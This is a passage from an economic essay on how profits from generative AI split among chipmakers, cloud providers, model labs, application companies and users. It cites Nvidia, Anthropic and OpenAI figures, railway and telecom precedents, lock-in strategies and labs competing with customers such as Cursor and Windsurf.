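Agrawal and colleagues found that prediction and judgement raise each other's value only if the judgement isn't too difficult. When there are many possible situations, the effect depends on whether better prediction lets the company automate the decision. They also assumed that judgement needs a person, which is a weaker assumption now that a general model can suggest what different outcomes might cost. But the grocer still owns the shop and the sales records, which would be harder for a software supplier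 to copy.

### Earnings at each layer

Chipmakers sell to cloud companies, which rent computers to the labs that train models. The labs sell answers to application companies, which sell products to users, although many companies are in more than one of these businesses. Nvidia and Amazon publish accounts. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares, and its third-quarter figures come from Bloomberg, as cited in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

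| Layer | Company and period | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, three months to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Net income of $65.3 billion, 56% of revenue |
| Cloud | Amazon's AWS, 2025 | About $129 billion | Operating income of about $46 billion, 35% of revenue |
| Models | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Adjusted operating margin of 11% |
| Models | OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Operating loss of $20.9 billion |

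The rows use different measures of profit, so small differences would mean little, but these are large. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%. Nvidia expects 71% to 72% in the following quarter, which would still be very high for a company that sells physical goods. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the quarter, more than half of its data-centre sales. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which is probably the most serious threat to Nvidia's margin.

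AWS also earns money from storage, databases and ordinary computing, and its accounts don't separate AI from the rest. Payments from AI labs give a better idea of how much cloud companies earn from AI. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on delivering its services in 2025, and close to half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion. A large part of the labs' revenue therefore goes to cloud companies.

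Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on which items are counted. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026 under standard accounting rules, most of it from revaluing notes that convert into shares, a change that involved no cash. Without that and several other items, including pay in shares, Anthropic made $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Pay in shares is a real cost to the owners, so the adjusted figure somewhat overstates its profit.

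Anthropic's revenue was less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. A company in a price war would not normally see its margin improve like this, but demand was growing very quickly, and even suppliers of interchangeable products can do well while demand exceeds supply.

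Anthropic has also signed seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, by Tully's count, and can't cancel about 70% of that by value. Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion. The lower figure is more than nine years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's pace. If the price of an answer falls faster than customers' use grows, Anthropic's revenue will fall, but it will still have to pay for the contracts it can't cancel.

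Investors seem to expect model makers to keep much of the money. Before the share sale, Tully put Anthropic's expected value at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. The lower figure is more than 240 times the company's annualized third-quarter adjusted operating profit, which makes sense only if investors expect that profit to grow enormously.

The evidence is weakest for applications, because few young companies that build on general models publish accounts. Established business software has earned gross margins of 75% or more for decades, according to Narayanan and Kapur, and Oracle and SAP became very large by selling it. Software built on models has an extra cost because each request uses computing. The captioning company's gross margin was 80% when its API bill was $2 and 98% when the bill was 20 cents. A coding tool that sends long requests to the strongest models may keep a much smaller share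 of its revenue.

Some of the money in the lower layers has not yet come from users. Nvidia's data-centre sales are running at about $430 billion a year. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) estimate that private firms in the United States expected to spend about $280 billion on AI in 2026, including software, hardware and staff training. The two figures don't cover exactly the same market, because Nvidia sells worldwide and consumers also pay for AI. But the gap suggests that many of Nvidia's customers are buying chips for demand they expect later.

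### The commodity trap

Narayanan and Kapur argue that neither the labs' losses nor their recent profits show who will do well in the long run. Through 1860, American railways earned an estimated 15% a year on their capital, counting indirect returns, because demand for transport exceeded supply. Then capacity caught up, competition reduced margins and many railways went bankrupt. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies expanded their network capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Airlines have typically kept 2% to 4% of revenue as net profit, often less than their cost of capital.

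Customers gained much more from railways and telecoms networks than the companies that built them did. Teece cites an estimate that railways saved Britain between 7% and 11% of its national income in 1865. Online businesses later made large profits using the networks that telecoms companies had paid for.

Mihir Kshirsagar, a Princeton colleague of Narayanan's, thinks instead that regulation held down the profits of railways, electricity and telecoms companies. If he is right, the history is a weaker guide to AI, because governments have not capped token prices. Narayanan and Kapur therefore also rely on Bertrand competition, and they believe frontier models satisfy its conditions unusually well.

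One calculation of the revenue the industry would need starts from estimates that investment in AI infrastructure will reach $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years from a net margin of 5% would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world economy. This probably overstates the revenue needed. Companies already subtract the cost of data centres, spread over their useful lives, when they calculate net profit, so requiring net profit to cover that cost counts it twice. If data centres last five years, the industry needs $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year to replace them, plus its other costs and a profit. That is still several times what American firms spend on AI now.

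Narayanan and Kapur see two ways out of the trap. A single lab could get so far ahead that it becomes close to a monopoly, which they think is unlikely. Or labs could sell finished products and services instead of plain answers through an API, which they expect to work. Enterprise software keeps its margins because another copy costs almost nothing, customers find it hard to leave, and the product stays useful for decades. Labs can't match the first advantage, because each answer costs money to produce, but they can make it harder for customers to leave.

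If a hotel's program only sends guests' questions to an API, the hotel can change supplier by editing a few lines and repeating its tests. Switching is harder if the hotel's staff have used one lab's assistant for two years, and it stores their past conversations, the hotel's documents and the rules for refunds, and connects to the booking system. Even if a competitor's model is just as good, the hotel would have to rebuild all that and retrain its staff.

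Narayanan and Kapur describe several other ways to keep customers. Contracts can commit them to a level of spending for years. Microsoft and Google can include AI in office software that companies already pay for, so it seems to cost nothing extra. Users may lose the ability to do a job without AI, or become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, so many users complained that it brought the model back. Clients also find it hard to judge advice, so they may stay with a supplier they trust, as they do with a lawyer.

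The labs have already started to move beyond selling API access to selling their own products. Most of OpenAI's revenue has long come from ChatGPT. Anthropic's still came mainly from its API in early 2026, but its coding product, Claude Code, was growing very quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur describe as perhaps the first major release designed to work like an employee. Companies spend far more on wages than on software, so a product of this kind could be the most profitable. It could also be the hardest to replace, since it would build up knowledge that nobody else in the company had.

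Some of these plans have gone badly or may never work. OpenAI's shop for customised versions of ChatGPT failed to hold customers. Much of the data that would make an assistant hard to replace belongs to businesses that keep it in Salesforce or SAP, where the labs can't easily reach it. Large customers may also insist on being able to take their data elsewhere. Labs want to charge for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint resolved, but customers could then put several complaints in one ticket, and suppliers could close tickets without solving the problem.

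The argument seems stronger on products than on models. Demirer and colleagues found that buyers on OpenRouter in 2025 paid far more for some closed models than for open ones with similar scores, so models were less interchangeable than Narayanan and Kapur assume. Narayanan and Kapur reply that the market has not settled yet, which may well be true but is hard to test until progress slows. If the labs lock in customers, Narayanan and Kapur expect higher costs for businesses and less competition. They want governments to consider rules on moving data between suppliers before that happens.

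### Other forecasts of who will profit

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, expects labs to keep high margins because computing power is scarce. Narayanan and Kapur report this view but consider the shortage temporary.

Scarce capacity removes one of the conditions for a price war. Suppose two hosts can each process 50 units a day at a cost of $1 a unit, and customers would buy 150 units a day at $3. Neither host gains by charging $2.90, because each already sells everything it can produce. The price stays well above cost until someone adds capacity.

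The hosts may not keep the extra $2. If chips are the scarce item, the chipmaker can raise its prices and take most of the gain. A lab benefits from a shortage mainly if it has already secured computing power at a lower price. Anthropic's long contracts could therefore be very valuable if the shortage lasts, but a heavy burden if it ends. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, so the company is evidently preparing to sell many more chips, which would help end the shortage.

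The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo expect profit to go to companies at the two ends of the chain, those that own hardware because it is in short supply, and those that put models to work because reorganising a business is difficult. Nvidia's accounts strongly support the first prediction. The second has less evidence behind it, but it fits what Agrawal says about judgement, since a hospital or a bank needs people who know how it works. Narayanan and Kapur largely agree about where the profits will go but think that labs can do the difficult work of reorganising businesses themselves. Some labs already send engineers to customers' offices or work with consulting firms.

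Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, predicts that companies doing the most advanced work will pay high prices for the labs' own products, while everyone else will be content with open models. He also expects labs to let their API businesses decline to protect the more profitable products. This would undermine the original forecast, because developers could no longer build the best machine learning into their own software.

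Some small signs support Lambert, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning, but the evidence against him is much stronger for now. According to Tully, Anthropic had 11,900 business customers worth more than $100,000 a year each, up from 950 in September 2025. Its API produced most of its revenue early in 2026, so neglecting it would be expensive.

### Labs that compete with their customers

Teece warned that a company's partner may copy its product and become a competitor. Companies that build on a lab's API face that risk from the lab, most clearly in coding tools. Cursor, a code editor made by the start-up Anysphere, relied heavily on Anthropic's models when Anthropic launched a competing tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. That October, Cursor released its own coding model, which reduced its dependence on Anthropic.

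An example with invented prices shows why the lab has the advantage. An independent tool charges a customer $100 a month and pays the lab $80 for the API tokens the customer uses, which cost the lab $40 to produce. The tool makes $20 and the lab makes $40. If the customer moves to the lab's own tool at $100, the lab makes $60. The lab could charge as little as $80 and still make $40, but the independent tool would make nothing at that price.

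If the lab charged less than $80, it would earn less from each customer it took from the tool than it had earned by selling to the tool. It would have a reason to do so only if the low price also drew people from another lab's model, or if it expected customers to stay and pay more later. The first reason is realistic because several labs compete for programmers. Narayanan and Kapur mention critics who think the labs sell subscriptions below cost. An independent tool paying API prices could not match such prices for long.

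A lab can also stop selling to a customer. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes another coding tool, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Press reports at the time said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase never happened, but by then Windsurf had been forced to find other ways to offer Claude to its customers.

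Other products built on an API may be in less danger. Coding is a large market that the labs know well, because their own staff write software. A lab has much less reason to build a booking system for small hotels, where it would have to learn the trade and find thousands of small customers. The labs also face competitors in the layers below and above them. They often rent computers from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also sell AI products and already have contracts with most large businesses.

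### What users gain

Users gain when competition cuts prices, and the price of a given quality of answer has fallen very quickly. How much the answers are worth to users is harder to measure. In March 2026, Barrero and colleagues at the Atlanta Federal Reserve and several universities asked American executives what their firms spent on AI. The average was $1,358 per employee in 2025, and the executives expected it to be $2,068 in 2026.

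A few firms account for much of this spending. More than half of firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Professional and business services firms expected to spend $3,470 per employee, and manufacturers nearly $900. These totals include training and technical support as well as software, so AI suppliers receive only part of the money.

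In a survey that the same group published in February, 78% of American firms used AI, but executives reported little effect on productivity so far. They expected a gain of 2.25% over the next three years. For an employee who produces $150,000 of output a year, that would be worth $3,375 a year, about $1,300 more than the average spending per employee for 2026. This estimate is rough because the $150,000 is an assumption and executives who have just approved a large budget may be too optimistic. But if they are right, the average firm will keep a substantial share of the value, and firms that spend only $200 per employee may do even better.

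Workers may not share in the gain. The executives also expected to employ 1.2% fewer people over the three years because of AI, so some of the firms' savings would come from wages. Over the next 12 months, they expected AI to reduce their demand for workers without college degrees by 1.1% and for workers with degrees by 0.8%.

Firms may not keep all their gain either, because they compete with one another just as captioning companies do. If one accountancy firm uses AI to prepare tax returns in half the time, it can charge the same fees and earn more. Once most of its competitors buy the same tools, clients can ask for a lower price, and the firm will keep the saving only if it offers something the others can't.
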